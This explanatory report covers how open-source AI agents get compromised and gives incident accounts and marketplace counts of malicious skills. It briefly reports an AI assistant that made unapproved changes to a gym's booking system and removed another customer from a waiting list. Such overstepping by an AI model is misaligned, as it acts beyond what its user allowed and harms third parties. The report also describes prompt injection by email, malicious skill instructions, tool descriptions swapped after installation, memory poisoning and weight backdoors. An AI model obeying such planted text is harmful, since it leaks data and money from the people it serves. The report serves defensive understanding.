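# Open-source AI and the risk of compromised or infected agents

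## What agents are made of and how they can be compromised

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output becomes actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists the usual parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this guidance with its New Zealand counterpart, NCSC-NZ, and four agencies in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Hardly anyone who runs an agent has written all of these parts. People download a model from one public site, install the software around it from another, and add connectors and written instructions by strangers. An agent is compromised when it serves an outsider's ends because somebody has tampered with one of its parts or with the text it takes in.

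A small accounting firm might use an AI office assistant made almost entirely by strangers. The assistant runs on the firm's own computer, using a model the firm downloaded for free. It has two skills, which are folders of written instructions, one for preparing invoices and one for writing up meetings. A connector lets it read and send the firm's mail.

### Open source, open weights and fully open models

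Open-source software comes with its source code, the text programmers write to build a program, under a licence that lets anyone read, change and share it. A patient reader can work out what the program does from its code. But a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the developer keeps other parts private.

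The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its Open Source AI Definition requires a model's weights, the complete code for training and running it, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Developers may describe data they cannot share instead of publishing it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that the training data is a neural network's source code, since the data is what programs it. The initiative replies that open-source AI should also be possible in fields where nobody can legally release the data. That is a reasonable position on licensing, but Schneier's point matters more for detecting tampering, because a description of a dataset gives little chance of finding a few harmful examples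 inside it.

Some developers publish everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss release with 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, includes the training code, the training datasets and a saved copy of the model from each stage of post-training, so outsiders can check at which stage a behaviour appeared. *Olmo 3* (2025) distinguishes such fully open models from open-weight ones, and reports that its own 32-billion-parameter base model scores within a few points of strong open-weight rivals in mathematics and code.

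Most downloads are of less open models, whose training data is undisclosed. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main public site for models, and found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. "Open-source AI" usually means open weights, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), another study of downloads, uses "open-weight" as the most precise term for the models it counts.

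### Who can change each part, and when

The developer shapes a model during training, and anyone whose web pages end up in the training data also shapes it slightly. After release, other people compress the weights to fit smaller machines, or train them further, and upload their own versions. Longpre and colleagues describe these intermediaries as a new layer between developers and users. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those uploaded by lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads (16.4%). DeepSeek's came second with 9.6%. The accounting firm may well have got its model from one of these intermediaries. The file on the firm's disk then stays the same until somebody replaces it.

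The harness is the software around the model that feeds it text, carries out its tool calls and stores the agent's memory. Its maintainers can change it with every update. A popular open-source example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine and works with a separate model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's. Users give it instructions through messaging apps like Signal and Telegram. Its access to mail, calendars and files accounts for much of its appeal and most of the worry about it. In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict its use in state agencies and banks. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, is easier to install, but its sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted code, is off by default.

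The harness is built on packages, which are reusable pieces of code from public registries such as npm and PyPI. Installing one package usually installs others, so a user who installs a single program may receive code from hundreds of maintainers. Any of these maintainers, or anyone who steals a maintainer's login, can publish a new version, and users receive the new code the next time they install or update.

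The assistant's mail connector is an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic released this standard in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA) explains in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the model produces a structured request, client software turns it into a protocol message, the server matches it to a tool, and the result returns by the same route. The server also supplies a written description of each tool, which is added to the model's input. Whoever runs the server can change the tools and their descriptions at any time. The NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or access to data without fresh approval. In one demonstration the agency describes, a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it after the second use, and the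 agent's client then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages. The programmer Simon Willison argues that client software should at least alert users when a description changes.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the skill format, which is now an open standard called Agent Skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session. The model therefore receives some text written by the skill's author even if the skill is never used. When a task seems to match a skill, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, opening other files or running scripts as needed. It can run a script without the model reading it first. The author can change a skill with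 each update, and Red Hat's *Agent Skills* (2026) adds that scripts may have their own dependencies and that loose permissions on the folder let other people alter its contents.

Instruction and memory files are plain text that the harness loads when it starts. A user or colleague writes standing orders in the instruction files, such as which manager should receive copies of invoices. The agent uses the memory files to keep notes between sessions. Anyone with access to the folder can edit both, and so can any program running under the user's account. Memory files are more exposed because the agent writes to them while working, and what it writes depends on what it has just read.

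### Four ways to compromise an agent

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component that they install or update. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the US government later identified the intruders as Russian intelligence. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a hidden entry point in XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux systems. A contributor had planted it after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust.

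Ordinary malware can infect agents too. It could be in a package that the assistant's harness depends on, in a script in its invoice skill, or even in the model file, since some older file formats can carry code that runs when software loads the model. The malware could copy the firm's client files without involving the language model, while the assistant continued to prepare invoices correctly.

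A backdoor in the weights makes the model itself do something unwanted when its input contains a certain trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model this behaviour. Researchers have repeatedly planted such backdoors in experiments. The firm's model might pass every test its new owners thought of, then put the wrong bank account on an invoice after processing a client's letter that contains the trigger.

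Tampered code and tampered weights have to be searched for differently. A malicious program contains the instructions that do the harm. Its author may disguise them, but an analyst can compare the program line by line with the previous version, or run it in isolation and watch which files it opens. A weights file has no line that corresponds to changing a bank account. Comparing two versions shows that many numbers differ, but they would also differ after honest retraining. A cryptographic fingerprint can confirm that the firm's copy matches the one the developer published, which rules out a swap after publication, but it can't show what happened in training.

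*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) states this separation as a formal proposition. If a check reads only one layer of the agent and an attack's payload is entirely in another, the check receives the same input with or without the attack, so it adds nothing to the chance of detection. The proof nearly restates its premises, but it still follows in practice that a clean malware scan of a model file is no evidence that the model lacks a backdoor.

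An attacker can compromise an agent through instructions in a skill or tool description, without malicious code or tampered weights. The meeting skill could mix sensible advice on taking minutes with an instruction to send each transcript to an outside address. Software that looks for malicious code would treat this instruction as ordinary prose. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct Claude, its model, to leak data, and advises users to read through any skill from a less trusted source before installing it. Public marketplaces have carried malicious skills.

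Prompt injection from content can compromise an assistant even when all its components are sound. A stranger can send the firm an email with instructions planted in it, and the assistant, which reads the mail as part of its job, follows them. ASD's ACSC describes nearly the same case, in which phishing emails get a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Skill and tool descriptions exploit the same weakness, but only after the user installs something, whereas anyone who knows the firm's address can send it an email.

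### Data, commands and the user's authority

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this weakness with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that fix in advance which part is the command and which part is data. A language model has no such division, because it receives the user's request, the skill and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of words). Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by marking the data as data or training the model to favour real instructions. David C doubts that any of these measures will remove the problem, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that a less privileged person can trick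 into using its powers.

Chu attributes the same failure to how agents rank the sources they trust. An agent should trust its developer most, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and last anything it finds in its surroundings. In practice, most agents treat that last source as though it had authority.

The harm a planted instruction can do depends on the agent's powers. A chatbot that obeys one produces bad text, but the office assistant holds the firm's mail login and can send messages under the firm's name. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026), an opinion piece by two security practitioners, argues that a malicious library has the access of the program that contains it, while a malicious skill runs inside an agent that already holds the user's permissions for mail, calendar, files and internal systems. This somewhat overstates the difference,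 since a package on a personal computer often runs with all of the user's rights too. But agents do combine access that would otherwise stay separate. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users gave it blanket access to both their private and public repositories, so a compromised tool could read from the private ones and publish in the public ones.

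David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the accounting firm's assistant could read strangers' mail, but it could not open client files or send anything while doing so. Applying the rule strictly would remove much of the reason for having the assistant.

### When a compromise becomes an infection

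A compromise is an infection if the tampering persists between sessions or can pass to other agents. An injected instruction that works once and disappears when the session closes is not an infection. But if the stranger's email gets the assistant to record in its memory that a supplier has a new bank account, that note comes back in later sessions, even if someone has deleted the email. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, lists this kind of attack, called memory poisoning, separately from supply-chain weaknesses and hijacked goals. Chu explains that memory poisoning is hard to catch because planting the note looks like a normal write to memory, using it later looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

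A compromise can persist in several ways. A malicious skill persists for as long as it stays installed, and an agent with a backdoored model is infected from its first day. The cases differ most in how to clean the agent. Deleting the skill does not remove any notes it caused the agent to write. Wiping the memory does not remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights, which are stored separately. The firm would have to replace or repair the model.

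A compromise can spread between agents through several channels, including messages, shared files and any output that another agent takes as input. The NSA warns that a downstream agent may treat such output as a command. If the firm's assistant corresponds with a client's assistant, an instruction that includes an order to pass it on could spread from one to the other. Chu describes the same danger inside a single company, where one compromised agent can reach the rest because they trust each other's messages.

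### Two neighbouring problems

Agents also act against people's wishes with no outsider involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that, in August that year, made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The article mentions no tampering and treats the case as goal misalignment, in which an agent completes its task through a shortcut its user did not intend. Vetting components would not have prevented it. Backdoors are the hardest kind of compromise to distinguish from misalignment, since a backdoored model also misbehaves because of its training. The difference is whether somebody put the behaviour there on purpose, which a record of the agent's actions may not show.

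Malware that merely uses a model is different from a compromised agent. Criminals can have a language model write their code, for instance, without turning anyone's agent against its user. An August 2025 attack on NX, a tool for software developers, is a borderline case. According to Badlani and Bansal, the attacker used AI coding assistants on developers' machines to search for secrets. Nobody had to alter the assistants, because the malware could give them instructions from the user's own account. It seems best to class this as malware, because removing the malicious program would leave the assistants as they were before the attack.

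### The kinds of evidence

Incident reports show that an attack happened outside the laboratory. Many come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and they can't include attacks that nobody noticed. Counts of malicious items in marketplaces show how many are available, but seldom how many agents loaded one. Laboratory experiments can measure an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs, but not how often anyone attempts the attack. Tests of defences show only how well they work against the attacks the testers chose. Official assessments, such as the six agencies' guidance, combine expert judgement and usually add no new measurements.

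Research effort is also uneven. Chu sorted 116 papers, published between 2021 and April 2026, by the layer of the agent they concern and by the delay between planting an attack and the resulting harm. Some papers fit more than one category, which gave 144 assignments. Only nine of these (6.3%) covered attacks that cross sessions, lie dormant or build up slowly and that target coordination between agents, the supply of components or oversight. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested for attacks with such delays at any layer. One person did the sorting. The search also left out vendors' advisories and most security-conference talks, where much of the practical work on packages and connectors appears, so the real gap is probably narrower than the figure suggests.

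## Reported attacks on the software that agents depend on

Between July 2025 and June 2026, attackers got malicious code into several widely used pieces of AI software, and most of the affected projects later published an account of what went wrong. In the three cases from 2025, the attacker tried to get an AI assistant to act for them, or changed what one of its tools did. The 2026 attackers wanted passwords and access keys, and used agent software to reach machines that hold many of them. None of these attacks required much knowledge of language models. The attackers mostly got in through the way ordinary open-source projects publish their software, for instance through a build system that held a key with too many permissions, or a maintainer who clicked a link.

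### Attacks that put an agent or its tools to use

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that programmers can install as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an outsider added malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the automated release process included it in version 1.84.0. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token in the build system, which had wider permissions than it needed and let the attacker write to the repository. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the planted commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. The public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), states that the code was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line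 agent, so the attacker apparently intended the assistant to do the deleting.

The attack failed because of a syntax error. AWS reports that the code never ran, but according to the vulnerability record, it started when the editor did and could not complete its call to the agent. AWS found no changes to customers' systems. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Its bulletin of 23 July doesn't give the release date of the bad version, so it doesn't establish how long people could install it. The case proves that an outsider could get instructions for a coding agent into a large company's official release, but the instructions never reached the agent, so it is unknown whether the agent would have obeyed them.

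The Nx attack a month later did run on users' machines. Nx, which the previous section classed as a borderline case, is a build system (software that assembles and tests programs) with about six million installations a week. On the evening of 26 August 2025, US Eastern time, someone used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx and several companion packages on npm. Once installed, they searched the computer for credentials and uploaded what they found to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Strumpflohner reports in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's review of the incident, that the malware also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, telling them to list configuration files and other text files.

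Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, calls this the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft. But an ordinary script could have compiled the same list, so it isn't clear that the assistants added much. The attackers may have used them because the user had already given them permission to read files.

The harm is better documented than in most such cases because the attacker left the stolen data in public repositories. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain compromises, counts more than 1,400 of them. Semgrep's *Security Alert* (2025), from a company that sells code-scanning tools, estimated the following day that at least 1,400 people were affected, probably by counting the same repositories and assuming one victim for each. Semgrep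 also reported that somebody had already used the stolen credentials to make victims' private repositories public.

The maintainers' advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV republishes as *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), gives a candid timeline of the attack. On 21 August the team added an automated check on outsiders' proposed changes. The check had a flaw that let an outsider run commands with the project's permissions, and a stranger pointed this out on X the same night. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the check from the main branch within half an hour, which everyone thought solved the problem. But older branches still contained the check, and the team believes that the attacker used one of them on 24 August to reach the publishing token.

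The advisory's timestamps show that most of the malicious versions were available for four hours and twelve minutes, although Kurmi gives just over five hours. Two lesser packages stayed up until the next morning, nearly twelve hours after their release. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. Its Visual Studio Code extension fetched the latest version of the package to check the version number, so opening the editor during those hours was enough to run the malware. The advisory lists other ways that packages may be installed without the user intending it, including by AI agents.

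Strumpflohner credits the discovery to missing provenance, the signed record of where a release was built, but the advisory's timeline suggests that users raised the alarm on GitHub first. A team member noticed almost an hour and a half later, and the missing record then showed the team that the packages had not come from its own build system. npm had installed them despite the missing record. Nx has since stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, and a person must now approve each release with a second login factor. The team must also approve any automated run that an outside contributor triggers, and the editor extension no longer fetches the package to check its version.

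The third case from 2025 involved an impostor package rather than a break-in. In September, a developer unconnected with Postmark, a commercial email-sending service, published an npm package called postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email through Postmark. The package worked as advertised until version 1.0.16, which also sent a hidden copy of emails to an outside server. Postmark says it had not published its own MCP server on npm, so users had no official package there to compare it with.

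Postmark describes the developer as building trust over 15 versions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the developer built that trust in two days. The Stack reports that the security company Koi Security discovered the copying, and that the package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer. OSV's database entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. Paubox, which sells email security, puts total downloads at 1,643, including the harmless versions. Nobody has published a count of the emails copied. Installed copies kept working after the package left npm, so users had to remove them themselves.

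The language model worked correctly in this attack. If the accounting firm from the previous section had installed this connector, its assistant would have written a correct invoice and called the correct tool with the client's address. The tool would then have added a recipient. A log of the model's output and requests would look normal, and the evidence would be in the outgoing mail. Amazon Q's attacker, by contrast, targeted the agent's instructions, so a log of that agent's requests would have contained some evidence of the attack.

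### From the Trivy scanner to the LiteLLM gateway

The attacks of March 2026 are the clearest example of how one stolen credential leads to the next compromise. Aqua Security maintains Trivy, an open-source security scanner that many software projects run automatically with each new build. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives programs a single way to call models from many providers, so many agent frameworks include it. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, puts LiteLLM's installations at roughly 15 to 20 million a week.

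According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attack on Trivy began in late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in its automated build environment and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a copy of the vulnerability record, gives the likely reason, which is that the team did not revoke all the credentials at once. Replacing them took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as the team issued them.

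On 19 March the attacker returned and published a malicious release of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service. The redirection probably did more damage, because it affected projects that hadn't updated anything. A project that requested an old version by its label now received the attacker's code instead. The malware ran before the real scan and didn't interfere with it, so users saw the output they expected while the malware sent their build systems' secrets to the attacker.

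Aqua Security says its team identified and contained the attack about three hours after it began, but its own list of exposure times shows that the poisoned GitHub component remained a danger until 05:40 UTC the next morning. On 22 March the attacker returned, published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub (a site for ready-made software images) and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone who downloaded the affected images between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March may have had their credentials stolen.

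LiteLLM was one of the projects that used Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in the project's build system. The system fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version, ran every build step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM in that environment. Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials, which a scanner doesn't need. The attacker then bypassed the build system and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI on 24 March. The project's source code stayed clean, so a user who read the repository would not have found the malicious code.

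Dholakia and Jaff describe the Trivy connection as their current understanding, while PyPI states it without qualification. The timing fits, and Datadog Security Labs places both compromises in a single campaign that also affected npm, Aqua's internal GitHub repositories and the security company Checkmarx. The Trivy malware contained a comment identifying its makers as TeamPCP, a criminal group that specialises in cloud systems. Aqua Security notes that the comment could be a false flag, but considers the attribution plausible because the methods resemble the group's earlier work.

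The malicious LiteLLM versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, then sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that people who never chose to install LiteLLM may have received it through an agent framework or an MCP server that depends on it. Customers who ran the company's official Docker image were not affected, because that image uses fixed versions of its dependencies. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases.

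Published figures for the exposure differ widely. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. PyPI measured two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's numbers deserve more weight because it runs the registry and performed the quarantine. Despite its 40-minute figure, LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check for infection. No figure exists for the number of victims, and the download counts do not measure it, because a single automated build may download the package many times in a day.

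People noticed the LiteLLM malware because a bug made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it was meant to steal from unnoticed (Trend Micro, 2026). Callum McMahon, who reported it to PyPI, used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and to decide what to do. Claude's suggestions included the registry's security address. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) links to McMahon's transcripts. PyPI received 13 reports from users in all.

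On 27 March, malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services, appeared on PyPI, which traces them to the same exposure through Trivy. PyPI explains that malware on a developer's machine collects publishing tokens for other packages, and those packages then carry the malware to more developers. Aqua Security told Trivy's users to treat their npm tokens as compromised, because the attackers were already using stolen tokens to spread malware on npm.

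The affected projects all changed how they handle credentials. Aqua Security locked down the service accounts and tokens of its open-source projects and began to reduce its reliance on long-lived ones. LiteLLM paused its releases and brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate. On 30 March it released a clean version from a rebuilt system that keeps testing, scanning and publishing in separate environments. Both LiteLLM and telnyx adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces stored tokens with ones that expire quickly. A thief has to use such a token almost immediately, whereas Trivy's attacker was still exploiting a February theft in late March.

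### The Mastra framework and North Korea

Mastra is an open-source framework for building agents. On 17 June 2026, an attacker republished more than a hundred of its packages on npm, adding only a dependency called easy-day-js, which imitated a date library with 57 million weekly downloads. The attacker had published a harmless version of easy-day-js about 18 hours earlier, then published a malicious one just before altering Mastra's packages. The altered packages listed the harmless version as the minimum, so npm automatically chose the newer, malicious one. A reviewer who looked up the listed version would have found clean code.

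The malware ran during installation, so a developer could lose control of a machine without ever starting an agent. Microsoft (2026), whose threat researchers analysed the malware, found that it gave the operator lasting remote access on Windows, macOS and Linux. It also gathered browser history and checked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Penligent, a security company, summarised several investigations in *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*. It reports that the samples recorded which wallets were present, but researchers did not find them copying the wallets' contents. However, the operator could send further programs later. On some machines, Microsoft saw the attacker install a second backdoor (a hidden means of remote entry) and gain the highest level of control over Windows. Microsoft does not give a number of victims.

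Reports differ on how the attacker obtained publishing rights. Snyk (2026), another security vendor, blamed the account of a former contributor whose access the project had never revoked. Mastra's own incident report, as Penligent relays it, traces the breach to a current employee who received a message from an already hijacked LinkedIn account, joined a call and clicked a suspicious link. Mastra's version is the better one, since the company presumably knows who its employees are. If it is right, removing old accounts would not have prevented the attack. Mastra required its maintainers to use a second login factor, but this did not help because publishing tokens could bypass it. Mastra has closed that route.

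Microsoft first noticed that the new version of the main package came from a person using an anonymous email service, with no matching change in the source code, while earlier versions had come from Mastra's automated build system. Microsoft's monitoring recorded the release within eight minutes. Mastra's team learned of the problem about two and a half hours after the first malicious upload and finished dealing with all the versions shortly before midnight, California time. The team lost access to some of its own packages for part of the evening. It could not withdraw six of the versions and could only mark them as deprecated.

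Two days later Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that steals cryptocurrency and mainly targets the financial sector. Microsoft based this on the servers used and on what the attacker did after getting in, especially the use of a second backdoor seen in the group's earlier campaigns. Microsoft also blames the group for the April 2026 compromise of Axios, a popular web-programming package. Outsiders can't easily check a single company's attribution, but tools that recur across campaigns are better evidence than the signature in Trivy's malware, which anyone could have typed. If Microsoft is right, the motive was probably money, and Mastra's users were valuable targets because developers' machines hold keys and wallets.

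Published counts of the malicious packages differ. Mastra attributes 116 to the stolen token, Microsoft reports more than 140, and the security firm JFrog found 143 plus the fake date library. Penligent explains that the investigators counted different things at different times.

### How long discovery took

The maintainers' and registries' timelines allow a rough comparison of response times. The figures for Trivy and Mastra are approximate. "First warning" means the first user report or, if the timeline gives none, when the team became aware of the attack.

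| Component | Malicious release to first warning | Malicious release to removal | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, main packages | 1 h 58 min | 4 h 12 min | OSV |
| Trivy's GitHub component | 2 h 55 min | 12 h | Aqua Security |
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | PyPI |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min | PyPI |
| Mastra | 2 h 33 min | 5 h 45 min | Penligent |

These were quick responses by volunteers and small teams, several of them outside working hours, but they were still too slow for a popular package. LiteLLM's malicious versions were downloaded about 780 times a minute on average, so even a response within half an hour would have allowed more than 20,000 downloads. PyPI therefore recommends that developers wait before installing new releases, for example for three days, except when they need urgent security fixes. A three-day delay would have kept out all the npm and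 PyPI packages in the table. It would not have stopped the attack on Trivy's GitHub component, where the attacker put new code under old labels, and it would have been too short for postmark-mcp, which went at least a week without public warning. If everyone waits, there may also be fewer users to report problems, and the registries' partners who scan new packages would have to find more of the malware themselves.

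These reports show which routes work, but they are a poor guide to how often attackers use them. PyPI alone receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most of the malware found there arrives in new projects. Few people would write a detailed account of that malware, whereas hijacks of famous packages attract investigators and therefore dominate the reports.

The known cases are also biased towards clumsy attackers. LiteLLM's malware crashed its hosts, Nx's displayed the stolen data in public, and Mastra's attacker skipped the usual publishing system. The quietest attack, postmark-mcp, did its ordinary job well and lasted the longest. A more careful attacker with a less popular package might not have been caught at all. Tampered models are even more likely to go unnoticed, since backdoored weights need not crash anything or contact a strange server. Their absence from the incident reports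 is therefore weak evidence that none are in use.

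## Counts of malicious skills and models in public marketplaces

Marketplace studies avoid some of the bias of incident reports by examining all or a sample of the items on a site and counting the malicious ones. For skills, published estimates of the malicious share range from 0.16% to about 17%. Most of the variation comes from what the researchers chose to count, and some comes from when they looked.

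### The first wave on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Criminals began publishing malicious skills there at the end of January 2026, as OpenClaw was becoming popular. OpenSourceMalware, a team that tracks malicious software, counted 28 published from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February.

VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) that it had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds of them. A single account had published 314 of the malicious skills. They posed as tools for jobs such as tracking shares or social media, but their setup instructions included downloading and running a program from elsewhere. When VirusTotal examined one of them, no antivirus engine flagged it, because the package contained almost no code. The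 program for Mac users was a variant of Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

Koi Security, the company that exposed postmark-mcp, audited 2,857 ClawHub skills at about the same time. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from one campaign that it named ClawHavoc. The ClawHavoc skills relied on a fake prerequisite, a program that the skill claims to need but that is really malware. Fraudsters have long used this trick on people, but an agent with permission to run commands may install the malware itself.

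VirusTotal's 314 skills and Koi's 335 shouldn't be added together because they probably overlap heavily: both sets delivered the same malware by the same method in the same week. Later totals for the campaign are higher. *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes attackers who registered as ClawHub developers and uploaded skills in bulk. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites Antiy's total as 1,184.

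Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a Snyk technical report dated 5 February. They analysed 3,984 skills from a historical copy of ClawHub. Their scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), and manual review confirmed 76 as malicious (1.9%). They did not have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum. Eight of the 76 were still available when the report came out. At the high end, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills Bitdefender analysed in those first weeks carried malicious payloads.

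Koi's count is 11.9% of its sample, and the single account VirusTotal reported makes up about 10%. Around a tenth of ClawHub was probably malicious in early February, mostly because a few accounts had uploaded in bulk to a small site. OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub's new scanning had not blocked.

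### Two scans of larger marketplaces

Two academic studies, both with Yi Liu as first author, covered skills.rest and skillsmp.com. These sites index skills from public code repositories and are much larger than ClawHub was at the time. The first study, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looked for weaknesses of any kind. The team collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 and, after filtering, analysed 31,132 of them with a rule-based scanner and language models. They found at least one weakness in 26.1% of the analysed skills.

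That figure includes deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that might be dangerous if misused, and the team says its method can't reliably tell them apart. A skill counts as weak if it doesn't specify the version of a package it uses. In 5.2% of the skills, the team found high-severity patterns that it says strongly suggest malicious intent. But it assigned severity to each pattern in advance, without judging the intent behind any particular skill. Security-testing tools also raise the numbers because they routinely handle passwords and attack code. Without them, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

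*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds, planted fake keys for it to steal, and recorded its file and network activity. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

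The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the team reported them. The paper treats the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, but a marketplace operator has little reason to keep a skill that someone reports as malware.

The 157 confirmed malicious skills among 98,380 amount to about 0.16%, or one in 627. The rate was one in 538 on skillsmp.com and one in 1,199 on skills.rest. If the accounting firm had picked its two skills at random from the combined collection, the chance of at least one being confirmed malicious would have been about one in 314. But people don't pick skills at random, and many of the malicious ones imitated well-known brands to attract users. A single attacker had published 54.1% of the 157. Without that attacker, the rate would have been one in 1,366, so the overall rate reflects one person's activity more than the behavior of the average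 author.

The researchers call 157 a lower bound. To estimate how many malicious skills they had missed, they read 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. About 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. Extrapolating to all 4,130 adds roughly 80 skills and raises the rate to 0.24%. A further 93.2% contained what the researchers call dormant triggers, which had not activated within the 60 seconds. If all of those were malicious, the rate would be about 4%. The researchers don't say how many were, but they report that most of the skills that behaved suspiciously and were not confirmed as malicious in the manual review were harmless tools. The 0.16% is therefore best read as the share of skills that were observed behaving maliciously. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns.

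### What the known malicious skills do, and which scanners find them

Guo and colleagues built a large collection of malicious skills to test scanners, not to estimate how common such skills are. They started from public reports, searched for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from the version history of code repositories. Two researchers checked every skill. The collection contains 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, and two of those accounts published 81% of them.

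Of the 703 malicious skills, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. About a third targeted cryptocurrency. Only 12 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent itself by changing its goals, its identity or how it prioritizes instructions. One of these left behind a command that ran at the start of every later session, so the agent would have remained compromised even after the skill was removed. Another case included an instruction to spread to other agents.

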